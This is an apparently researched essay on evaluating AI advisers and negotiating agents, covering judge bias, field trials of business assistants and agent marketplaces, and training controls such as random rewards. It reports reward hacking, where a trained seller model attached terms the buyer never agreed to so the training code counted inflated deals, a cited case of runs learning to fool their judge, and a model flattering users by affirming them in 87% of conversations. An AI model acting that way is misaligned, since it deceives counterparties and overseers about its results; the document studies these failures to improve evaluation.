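The problem may get worse when a model is trained to raise a judge's score. In their study of persona collapse, Kumar and colleagues had one model pick the reply it rated highest out of 64, then had a second model score the same reply. The second judge's scores showed only 56% of the improvement that the first's did. Some of this gap is luck, because the highest of 64 noisy scores is usually an overestimate. In actual training, both judges' scores rose by about 0.4 points. Human raters thought the trained model's advice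 was more harmful than the original's, but both judges on average rated it less harmful. A second model judge can expose errors that only the first makes, but not errors that they share.

### A procedure for open-ended advice

The evaluator should first ask every adviser for one recommendation, the facts it depends on, and a few dated forecasts with probabilities. A forecast such as "The market leader will cut its price within six months, 70% likely" can be scored, unlike "Competition will be intense". A common score is the squared error of the probability, which is 0.09 if the price cut happens and 0.49 if it does not. Raters can check factual claims immediately, such as whether the company needs a licence, so their ratings depend less on a general impression of quality.

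The next step is to blind raters to the source of the advice. Removing names is not enough, because the raters in *When AI Gives Advice* marked the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human ones. Putting all the advice into one plain template helps, and asking raters to guess the source at the end shows how well the blinding worked. The template should set a word limit for every adviser, because cutting only the longer answers afterwards could remove the reasoning that made them better.

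At least two people should then rate each case independently. If they discuss it, the evaluator should keep their original scores and compare the revised ones with those of someone who did not take part in the discussion. Model judges should see each pair in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) sets aside verdicts that change with the order and hides a few deliberately poor proposals among the real ones. Its three raters spotted these in 11 of 12 judgements.

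Evaluators should report how many cases such filters remove. In that study, the model judge agreed with the human majority on 34 of 39 pairs, or 87%. The sample had 90 pairs, but the judge was consistent on only 60 of them, and the raters reached a clear majority on only 39 of those, so the 87% describes the easier cases.

Finally, the evaluator should calibrate every judge, human or model, on cases with known answers. These can be paired cases like the coffee roaster's, games with a computable payoff, or real decisions made after the model's training data ends. If the evaluator uses real decisions, there should be many of them, and the judge should not see the outcomes. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, includes a deliberately weak solution for each task and the best of at least two experts' attempts. The evaluator can use reference points like these to check whether a judge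 can tell bad solutions from good ones before asking it to compare good ones.

A judge's average accuracy on the known cases can hide a bias towards one model. Suppose a judge picks the better advice 70% of the time, and prefers the trained model's advice to the untrained model's in 60% of new cases. If its mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the trained model's advice is better in (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 75% of cases. But suppose the judge favours the trained model's style, and prefers that model's advice 80% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Its average accuracy is still 70%, but it would prefer the trained model's advice in 60% of cases even if training had improved nothing and each model's advice was better half the time. The known cases therefore have to include advice from both models, and the judge's error rate has to be measured separately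 for cases where the trained model's advice is better and cases where the untrained model's is.

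## Measuring advice and representation with real stakes

Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more in a year, but firms eight or more years old gained nothing, according to bank data on 124,000 firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*). However, the owners chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more ambitious or better funded. To find out what advice is worth, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it and then measure something the recipients care about, such as profit.

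### A business adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial, run with 640 small-business owners in Kenya between May and November 2023. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Of these owners, 322 were chosen at random to receive free access to an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions and offered more detail on any of them.

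The other 318 received business training guides as a placebo, because owners rarely use such guides. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business.

The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the assistant became available and four times after. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, measured in standard deviations, and split the owners into two groups at the median of earlier performance.

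| Owners | Effect of access (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The assistant's effect was 0.27 standard deviations higher for the stronger half than for the weaker half (p = 0.013).

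The trial found no average benefit but could easily have missed a worthwhile one. The top of the interval, 0.16 standard deviations, is about 4,500 shillings in monthly profit, or 17% of what the control group earned.

### Why the weaker businesses did worse

The two halves used the assistant in much the same way. About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones asked it at least one question, and the average owner received about 24 suggestions. The researchers also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which half the owner was in. It was right 49% of the time, while always guessing the larger half would have been right 52%. It did no better when guessing from the assistant's answers.

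The owners differed in what they did next. In follow-up surveys about recent changes to their businesses, 41% of the weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 53% of those with the assistant, according to the appendix to the published paper by Otis and colleagues. The stronger owners showed no such increase. They were more likely to credit the assistant and to describe specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power during blackouts.

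This is good evidence that the two groups acted on different suggestions, but weaker evidence that this difference caused the gap in profits. Discounts and advertising cannot be harmful in themselves, because 55% of the stronger owners in the control group mentioned them, a slightly higher share than among the weaker owners who had the assistant. The weaker owners may have cut prices too far, or cut them in businesses where lower prices brought in few new customers.

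*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the difference to judgement. Money could also explain it, because an owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, whereas a discount costs nothing up front. The researchers turned to the owners' descriptions after seven planned survey measures, including management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. A trial that randomly withheld suggestions to cut prices would test their explanation directly.

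### How firm is the finding?

Otis and colleagues registered their plan about two weeks before the typical owner completed the first follow-up survey. The plan was to split the sample by earlier performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Only performance made a detectable difference. Previous studies had mostly found that AI helps weaker workers more, so the researchers did not simply find what they expected.

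The owners reported their own revenue and profit, so grateful users might have exaggerated their success. Exaggeration could inflate the gain among the stronger owners, but it would not explain why the weaker ones reported doing worse.

The harm is better established than the benefit. After correction for multiple tests, the published p-values are 0.02 for the weaker half's loss, 0.02 for the gap and 0.09 for the stronger half's gain. The estimates also changed between versions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, gives the gap as "over 0.20" standard deviations instead of 0.27. It reports that the weaker half lost nearly 10% and the stronger half "may have" gained over 15%. The direction of the split is fairly credible, but its size is uncertain, and a newer model might produce a different split.

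Trials that could help settle this are still running. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes one with 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala, half of whom received a year's access to a customised model. It measures sales and profits, but has only about half as many participants as the Kenyan trial. If its results vary as much as the Kenyan trial's, it could reliably detect only a gap of at least roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations between stronger and weaker businesses.

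A larger trial in Tanzania will provide less evidence about profit. In *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) assigned 3,000 people to a voice assistant, recorded lessons, both or neither. Their main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence, and they treat income as exploratory. They expect about 300 interviews per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The loss among Kenya's weaker businesses was less than half that size, so the trial could miss a similar loss.

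Human advisers have done much better in at least one trial. Nordqvist (2026), in *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment*, reports on 930 entrepreneurs. Those who worked with volunteer marketing professionals had monthly sales 51.7% higher and profits 35.8% higher than the control group. The two trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that small businesses can gain a lot from good advice.

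### Agents that bargain for their users

The Kenyan owners could ignore the assistant's advice, but when an agent acts for its user, its skill affects the result directly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting their users again.

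Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The volunteers did not know that the models differed.

The same item often sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare its prices. Sellers got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.030), and buyers paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These differences are substantial given the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they could overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising trades.

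The volunteers' ratings showed no sign of this advantage. Volunteers scored each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and the two ends meant unfair to opposite sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. But opposite scores can cancel out in an average. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, a person who noticed bad deals on both sides of the market could still average 4.

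The rankings are easier to interpret. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. This split could be due to chance or to a real preference. Even if 70% of people preferred their results with Opus, a test with 28 people would detect that preference only about half the time.

The difference was also hard to notice. In the market whose deals Anthropic carried out, the average person took part in 5.4 deals, so at about $2.50 a deal, a better agent would be worth roughly $14. Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The experiment shows that prices can differ without satisfaction ratings differing, but it had too few participants to establish that people cannot tell when their agent is weaker.

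It also tested representation, not advice, and a model that bargains well is not necessarily a good adviser. Anthropic carried out the deals from only one market, in which every agent was Opus, so no one lost money by having Haiku as their agent. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, so they were probably more comfortable than most people with letting a model bargain for them.

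Price is only part of what a user gains. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned, which would not have been a useful purchase even at a low price.

### Influence is not the same as benefit

Maier and colleagues also found a difference between ratings and behaviour when they tested advice. In their experiment on donating part of a lottery prize, participants rated ChatGPT-5.5's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than human advice. Assuming roughly normal distributions, a randomly chosen person advised by the model would rate their advice higher than a randomly chosen person advised by a human about 74% of the time. Yet neither kind of advice detectably changed donations.

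The stakes were real, because the researchers would divide the prize as the winner had chosen. But there is no correct amount to donate. Giving £50 instead of £20 moves £30 from the donor to the charity, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much the donor values keeping the money compared with the charity having it. The experiment can therefore show whether advice changed people's decisions, but not whether the new decisions were better.

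People advised by the model gave £4.60 less on average than those without advice, with a 95% interval from about £10 less to £1 more. This result does not establish that advice changed the average donation, but it does not rule out a change either. Advice could also raise some donations and lower others without changing the average.

The model may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed what they were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. It also wrote about eight times as many words, which may have helped its ratings. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, which also weakens the comparison with human advice.

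In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, advice seemed to influence people more, but again there was no apparent benefit. The researchers assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people say they have followed a suggestion.

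Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored slightly lower on well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had nearly disappeared (−0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Those who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change their lives in some way may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

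Giving the model personal details raised the share of participants who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also improved well-being slightly more than advice without those details did, but not more than talking about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the conversation itself helped.

### Choices for a field trial

The main outcome of a trial should be as close as possible to what the advisee wants. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), 36 students who had practised with an AI scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for 16 who had not. The score is a proxy, because a better plan may not lead to a better business. A trial of a business adviser should measure profit, preferably from sales records or bank accounts as well as the owner's report.

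An evaluation also has to measure the outcome for the right person. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports that a sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10% in a trial on 100 websites. His company sells the agent. The trial also checked returns, complaints and unsupported claims, which could expose some harm to shoppers, but a sale would still count as a success if the shopper paid more than necessary and kept the item.

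Tannenbaum's main comparison includes every visitor, even those who never opened the chat, which avoids self-selection. Researchers can still estimate the effect on those who used the tool. In Kenya, 275 of the 322 owners with access used the assistant, or about 85%. If access made no difference to owners who didn't use it, the effect on users is the effect of access divided by 0.85.

A trial should last long enough to show the advice's lasting effects. A price cut lowers the margin immediately but may take months to attract regular customers, while an advertising campaign may bring only a brief rise in sales. The Kenyan trial followed owners for about two months after they got the assistant, so some of the weaker owners' losses could have been temporary. Several follow-ups over a year would show whether they were.

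Researchers should choose any subgroups before they see results and recruit enough people to compare them. With two equal subgroups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Assigning advice at random within each subgroup, as Otis and colleagues did for earlier performance and gender, also keeps the treatment and control groups comparable.

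Competition between participants can distort the result. Suppose advice raises a seller's profit by 10, and 6 of that comes from a rival in the control group. The advised seller then ends up 16 ahead of the rival, although the two together have gained only 4. This probably mattered little in Kenya, where the businesses were spread across the country, but it could matter more among 332 businesses in one city.

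One solution is to randomise whole towns as well as individual sellers. In some towns, half the sellers would receive advice, and in others, none would. Comparing unadvised sellers in the two kinds of town would show how much sellers lose when their competitors are advised. It would also help show what might happen if everyone had an adviser, since a discount that works for one seller may just start a price war if every seller offers it.

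The control group may also get AI advice elsewhere. The Kenyan assistant answered only approved users, but 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, according to the trial's appendix. (The researchers wrote in an article for managers that 80% had never used a generative AI tool, and the two figures cannot both be right.) A trial should therefore record which other AI tools people use, because it measures only what the new adviser adds to those tools.

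Finally, a trial can cost people part of their income. Otis and colleagues argue that their trial was ethical because nobody knew beforehand which group would do better, and because participants could stop using the assistant at any time. They also warned the owners that its advice might be wrong. Researchers running a new trial with struggling businesses could not claim the same uncertainty, because there is now evidence of harm. They should warn owners specifically about cutting prices, check the weaker businesses' profits partway through, and decide in advance what size of loss would end the trial.

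Safeguards can also change what a trial measures. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. The filter was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trial tested GPT-4o with a safeguard that ordinary users did not have.

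## Comparing the model before and after training

A field trial can show that a model's advice helps, but not that training improved the advice. To show that, an evaluator has to give the model the same test before and after training and keep everything else unchanged. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) made an unusually careful comparison of this kind in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*. They tested models as players, not as advisers, but a study of advice needs the same controls.

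### Four sellers, before and after

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters) to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The buyer and seller wanted opposite things on some terms, such as price, and had private preferences on the others, so both could gain by trading one term for another. The seller always spoke first, and each negotiation lasted at most 12 rounds.

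A program converted the final contract into the seller's utility, from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. The training reward was

reward = outcome − 0.05 × (malformed turns / all the seller's turns) − 0.05 × max(0, n − 9) / 3,

where n is the number of rounds and the outcome is the utility of the deal, or −0.3 if there is no deal. As an illustration, a seller who closes a deal worth 0.60 in round 11, with one malformed turn out of 11, earns 0.60 − 0.005 − 0.033 = 0.562. Even the worst contract beats no deal, so this reward never favours walking away, and the experiment cannot test whether a seller knows when to leave.

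The sellers trained with GRPO against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The evaluation used two held-out opponents (ones the sellers never faced in training), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Only Terra belongs to the same model family as the training buyers.

Every version of every seller then faced the same 1,152 negotiations. The researchers drew 64 random seeds, which fixed both sides' private preferences, and used each seed in nine kinds of deal against both buyers (64 × 9 × 2 = 1,152). One of the nine, the sale of a used car, was new to the sellers. The score is the average outcome, without the two small penalties.

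The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. All four sellers trained for 104 steps at a standard rate, and fresh copies trained for 56 steps at three times that rate.

| Seller | Score before training | Gain at the standard rate (95% interval) | Gain at the triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 (−0.019 to 0.021) | +0.037 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 (0.011 to 0.035) | +0.089 |
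| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 (0.052 to 0.075) | +0.076 |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 (0.064 to 0.092) | +0.080 |

Larger models gained more at the standard rate, but small models can learn to negotiate too. At the triple rate, shown in the last column, the 4.5B seller gained the most, and the three larger sellers gained similar amounts. The amount of training also matters. After 56 steps at the standard rate, the 31B seller had gained only 0.022, and most of its final gain came in the second half of training. The two small models also have a different architecture from the two large ones, so Tabacof and Joglekar draw no general conclusion about the effect of size.

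The trained 2.3B seller's score of 0.424 does not show that its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9% while the average utility of its completed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.496.

The untrained models' scores are needed to judge what training changed. At the triple rate, the trained 12B seller scored 0.601, well above Sonnet 5 (0.515) and Terra (0.504) in the same role. The untrained 12B model scored 0.525, so training improved a small model that already did as well as those two leading models.

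Small differences in the test can also change scores more than training does. An early version of the evaluation code deleted the seller's messages before the buyer saw them, and gave the seller half as many rounds as it had in training. Fixing these and other errors changed some scores by up to about 0.4, more than four times the largest gain in the table. The researchers discarded all the earlier results.

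### A higher score against one buyer

Before testing any seller, Tabacof and Joglekar fixed four checks for reward hacking:

- the deal rate must not collapse while utility rises
- the share of malformed turns must stay flat
- the average negotiation must not run to the time limit
- someone must read a sample of transcripts from every trained seller

They also trained another copy of the smallest model at ten times the standard learning rate. Its score rose from 0.422 to 0.473, a gain of 0.050 (95% interval 0.028 to 0.073). By score alone, it looks slightly better than the copy trained at three times the standard rate, which scored 0.460.

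The whole improvement came against Terra, the buyer related to the ones the seller had trained against. The seller gained 0.112 against Terra and lost 0.012 against Sonnet 5, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Tabacof and Joglekar count three failed checks. The deal rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%, while the utility of completed deals rose from 0.469 to 0.582. Malformed turns rose from 0.07% to 2.8%, and in 92% of its turns the seller leaked a fragment of its command code into its message to the buyer. In transcripts of failed negotiations, the seller repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. Only the average negotiation length, 14.4 of a possible 24 turns, stayed clearly within bounds.

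The seller had also learned a trick that worked only in training. A seller accepts an offer by sending a command, and it can attach contract terms to that command. The training code applied those terms before closing the deal. Suppose the buyer offers $40,000 and the seller accepts but attaches a price of $42,000. The training code would record a sale at $42,000, which the buyer never agreed to. The evaluation code ignored attached terms, so it would record $40,000.

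In the evaluation, 56% of this seller's closing acceptances included such terms. The figure was between 0% and 5% for the untrained sellers and those trained at the standard rate, and between 5% and 10% for the three larger sellers trained at the triple rate.

Attaching terms probably inflated the seller's score during training. In the validation runs at step 56, the copy trained at ten times the rate scored 0.621 and the copy trained at triple the rate scored 0.408, a gap of 0.213. The gap shrank to 0.013 in the final evaluation. The attached terms may not explain the whole change, because the prompts also differed between training and evaluation, and the buyers probably did too.

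The attached terms are reward hacking in the strict sense, because the seller earned reward for sales that no buyer had agreed to. Those terms cannot explain the gain against Terra, because the evaluation ignored them. That gain looks more like overfitting to a type of opponent. But the experiment had only one buyer from each family, so it cannot show whether the gain depends on the family or on something specific to Terra. The untrained model already scored 0.051 higher against Terra than against Sonnet 5.

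The four checks caught the bad seller, but they did not include the split by buyer, which the researchers added later along with several checks on style. A future study should specify that split in advance. It should also not rely on how far training has moved the model, because the 31B seller at the triple rate passed all four checks despite drifting further from its starting point than the bad seller (a KL divergence of 0.437 against 0.313).

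Testing a trained model against a held-out opponent is more informative when the untrained model faces that opponent too. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained earned about half as much reward against GPT-5.4 as against its familiar seller. This drop overstates the loss of skill, because the untrained version also did much worse against GPT-5.4, scoring −0.274 instead of 0.013. The gain from training therefore shrank only from 0.75 to 0.68, or to about 0.58 on the lower estimate of the trained buyer's reward. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that also training a model against earlier versions of itself could prevent such losses against new opponents.

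### How much the buyers lost

A seller can gain from a contract that is better for both sides or from one that leaves the buyer worse off. Tabacof and Joglekar compared the seller's and buyer's utilities in scenarios where both the trained and the untrained seller closed a deal.

| Seller and learning rate | Seller's gain | Buyer's change | Buyer's loss as a share of the seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
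| 12B, standard | +0.065 | −0.057 | 88% |
| 31B, standard | +0.078 | −0.072 | 93% |
| 12B, triple | +0.077 | −0.042 | 55% |
| 31B, triple | +0.080 | −0.039 | 48% |

At the standard rate, nearly all of the larger sellers' improvement was a transfer from the buyer, but at the triple rate about half of it was new value. The 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate gained 0.105, and its buyers lost 0.105. These proportions may be different in money, because each side's utility runs from its own worst contract to its own best, so 0.05 for the buyer may be worth more or less than 0.05 for the seller.

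The larger sellers also named specific terms in their first message much more often after training. The 12B seller did so in 2.4% of negotiations before training and in 76.6% after training at the triple rate. For the 31B seller, the share rose from 26% to 99.7%. If the buyers had accepted these opening terms unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 0.75, which is about 0.13 more than the final deals were worth.

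Much of the gain might therefore come from a habit of making a demanding first offer. The 4.5B seller is evidence that this habit doesn't explain the whole gain, because it gained the most at the triple rate but opened with terms in only 20.7% of negotiations. Tabacof and Joglekar did not test a scripted seller that names a fixed offer and waits, which they point out would have shown how much the habit alone could achieve.

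### Seven groups to compare

A before-and-after comparison shows that something in the training changed the score. Other groups are needed to find out what.

| Group | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | The starting point |
| Prompt only | Base model | What better instructions achieve without training |
| Supervised training only | Prompt only | What the model learns by imitating examples |
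| Preference training | Supervised training only | The effect of rewarding approval |
| Task reward | Supervised training only | The effect of rewarding results |
| Random reward | Task reward | How much of the gain depends on what the reward measures |
| Scripted player | Task reward | Whether a fixed routine would do as well |

The base model here is the model before the training under study, even if it had already learned to follow instructions. It should have the same settings and tool access as the trained versions.

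The prompt-only group is easy to add and easy to forget. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat what the original model can do with a better prompt, which requires no training. This applies to bargaining too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) improved models' bargaining both by prompting them and by fine-tuning them on data about human preferences. Researchers who tested only the fine-tuned model could credit training with an improvement that a paragraph of instructions would have produced.

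The supervised group matters because imitation and reinforcement learning can have opposite effects. They did in the bargaining experiments by Bergemann and colleagues, where comparing only the first and last versions of the model would have suggested that training did almost nothing.

A scripted player should bargain in the same scenarios as the model it is compared with, as in the tournament described in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026). The researchers placed nine language models, one at a time, in a small market with three fixed rivals on the same side: the tournament's weakest program, its strongest hand-designed program and its strongest program that had learned from data. One script is not enough, because a model that beats a poor script may still lose to a good one.

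### Why a random reward is a useful control

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a random reward can produce a large improvement, even though the reward gives the model no information about which answers are good. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO. In one version they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in another they set the reward by a virtual coin toss.

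Before training, the model answered 49.4% of 500 mathematics problems correctly. Training with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers that matched wrong labels raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. So a researcher who trained this model with a new reward and saw a gain of 20 points would have no reason to credit the reward.

Much of the improvement came from the model writing its reasoning as Python code more often, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

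A prompt could produce much of the same effect. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points without any training.

Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards improved the model because of clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards might then strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, though some runs still improved by chance.

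Others dispute this explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping provides no useful learning signal under random rewards, and report similar gains in models from other families. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to test problems that had leaked into the model's earlier training data. On newly made calculations, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too, so leaked problems cannot fully explain the effect.

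An evaluator can use the control without settling this dispute. In their later summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the researchers recommend testing several model families and including misleading rewards as a diagnostic. The random rewards that helped Qwen mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, so the size of the effect on one model is a poor guide to its size on another.

For a negotiator, a simple version is to compute the real rewards for a group of attempts at the same scenario and shuffle them among the attempts. The rewards keep the same average and spread, so the updates use advantages of the same size, but a good deal is no more likely than a bad one to get a high reward. The gain from training on the real rewards minus the gain from training on the shuffled ones estimates how much what the reward measures contributed.

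A single random-reward run is not a reliable control, because results vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards 16 times, starting from an accuracy of 13.5%. The average gain was 4.5 points, but one run reached 80%. An evaluator who saw only that run would conclude that the real reward added nothing, while one who saw only a typical run might miss the effect of random rewards.

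### How much evidence 1,152 negotiations provide

The first way to make a comparison more precise is to pair it. When both versions of a seller face the same scenario, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other and average the differences. Scenarios that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

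SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ × SE(A) × SE(B),

where SE is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between the two versions' scores.

The 4.5B seller shows the benefit of pairing. Its score had a 95% interval of 0.407 to 0.453 before training and 0.430 to 0.476 after training at the standard rate. If the two scores are treated as independent, the interval for the gain is about −0.01 to 0.06, which includes zero. The paired interval is 0.011 to 0.035. Without pairing, Tabacof and Joglekar would have needed about seven times as many scenarios to get the same precision.

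Repeating each scenario and averaging the results also helps, because it reduces the effect of randomness in the models' replies. For a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 percentage points when each model answers each problem once, and between 1 and 2 points when repeated answers are averaged.

#### Negotiations that share a seed

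The 1,152 negotiations are not independent, because each seed appears in 18 of them. If a seed happens to give the seller preferences that suit the trained version, it may do so in all 18. The standard correction, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and r is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. The values of r below are illustrative.

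| r | Design effect | 1,152 negotiations count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,152 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 623 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 262 |
| 1 | 18 | 64 |

Adding new seeds helps more than adding negotiations per seed, which soon stops helping much. With 64 seeds and r = 0.2, the effective number of negotiations cannot exceed 64 / 0.2 = 320, no matter how many kinds of deal and buyers the evaluator adds. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives a medical example of the same limit. With 15 clusters in each group and r = 0.05, a trial has at most a 62% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, however large the clusters are.

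Tabacof and Joglekar resampled whole seeds when they calculated their intervals, so they did not have to guess r. Ignoring clusters can make standard errors much too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

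#### Training more than once

Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once, so their intervals apply only to the particular sellers they trained. A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the data, and a different seed could have produced a better or worse seller. Running more negotiations with the same sellers can't show how much the results would vary between seeds.

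Changing the seed can affect results more than the change being tested. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three training runs that differed only in their seed, which was more than the effect of any change the researchers tested. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs collapsed because the model learned to fool the program judging it. With only one run, the researchers would have had an even chance of missing the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, therefore treats a two-point gain from a single seed as unsupported.

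Three runs can be enough to show a difference if the effect is large and steady. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two training methods on the same three seeds. The new method was ahead by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 with a standard error of 0.35. With only three observations, the evaluator must multiply the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65.

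An evaluator can also calculate where extra effort would help most. The 12B seller's gain has a standard error of about 0.006 from the choice of scenarios. Suppose, as an illustration, that gains vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. With five runs, the total standard error is

√(0.02² / 5 + 0.006²) = 0.011.

Four times as many scenario seeds would reduce it to 0.009. Twice as many training runs would reduce it slightly more. With five runs and the multiplier for small samples, the interval would extend about 0.03 on either side of the average, so it would exclude zero for a gain of 0.063 but not for a gain of 0.023.

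### A plan for testing both training signals

The plan below compares a preference reward with a task reward on one model, and tests the result as both an adviser and a player. Its numbers are all illustrative.

1. **Task.** A fixed model buyer or seller negotiates, and the model under study advises it before each offer. All the reinforcement learning uses this task, so the groups differ only in what earns reward.
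2. **Starting points.** Take one open model of about 12 billion parameters. Test it unchanged, then with carefully written instructions. Train five copies, each with its own seed, to imitate examples of good advice.
3. **Training signals.** Make three further copies of each of these five. Train one on a reward model fitted to advisees' choices between pieces of advice, made before they know the result. Train one on the advisee's payoff, and one on shuffled payoffs. Use GRPO and the same number of steps for all three, and tune the learning rate separately for each signal on scenarios that the final test does not use.
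4. **Scenarios.** Draw 96 new sets of private limits and preferences, including 32 in which no deal can benefit both sides. Use each set with three held-out opponents from different model families and with the model's side as both buyer and seller. This gives 576 negotiations for each version.
5. **Test as a player.** Let every version bargain for itself. Add a scripted player that opens with a demanding offer and concedes on a schedule.
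6. **Test as an adviser.** Give the same scenarios to an advisee model that none of the versions trained with. Include advisees with no adviser and with a placebo adviser, and assign the type of advice for whole games. Let the script advise as well, by recommending its own next offer.
7. **Outcomes.** Make advice value the main outcome for advisers and average payoff the main outcome for players. Record ratings, uptake, the other side's payoff and the results against each opponent separately.
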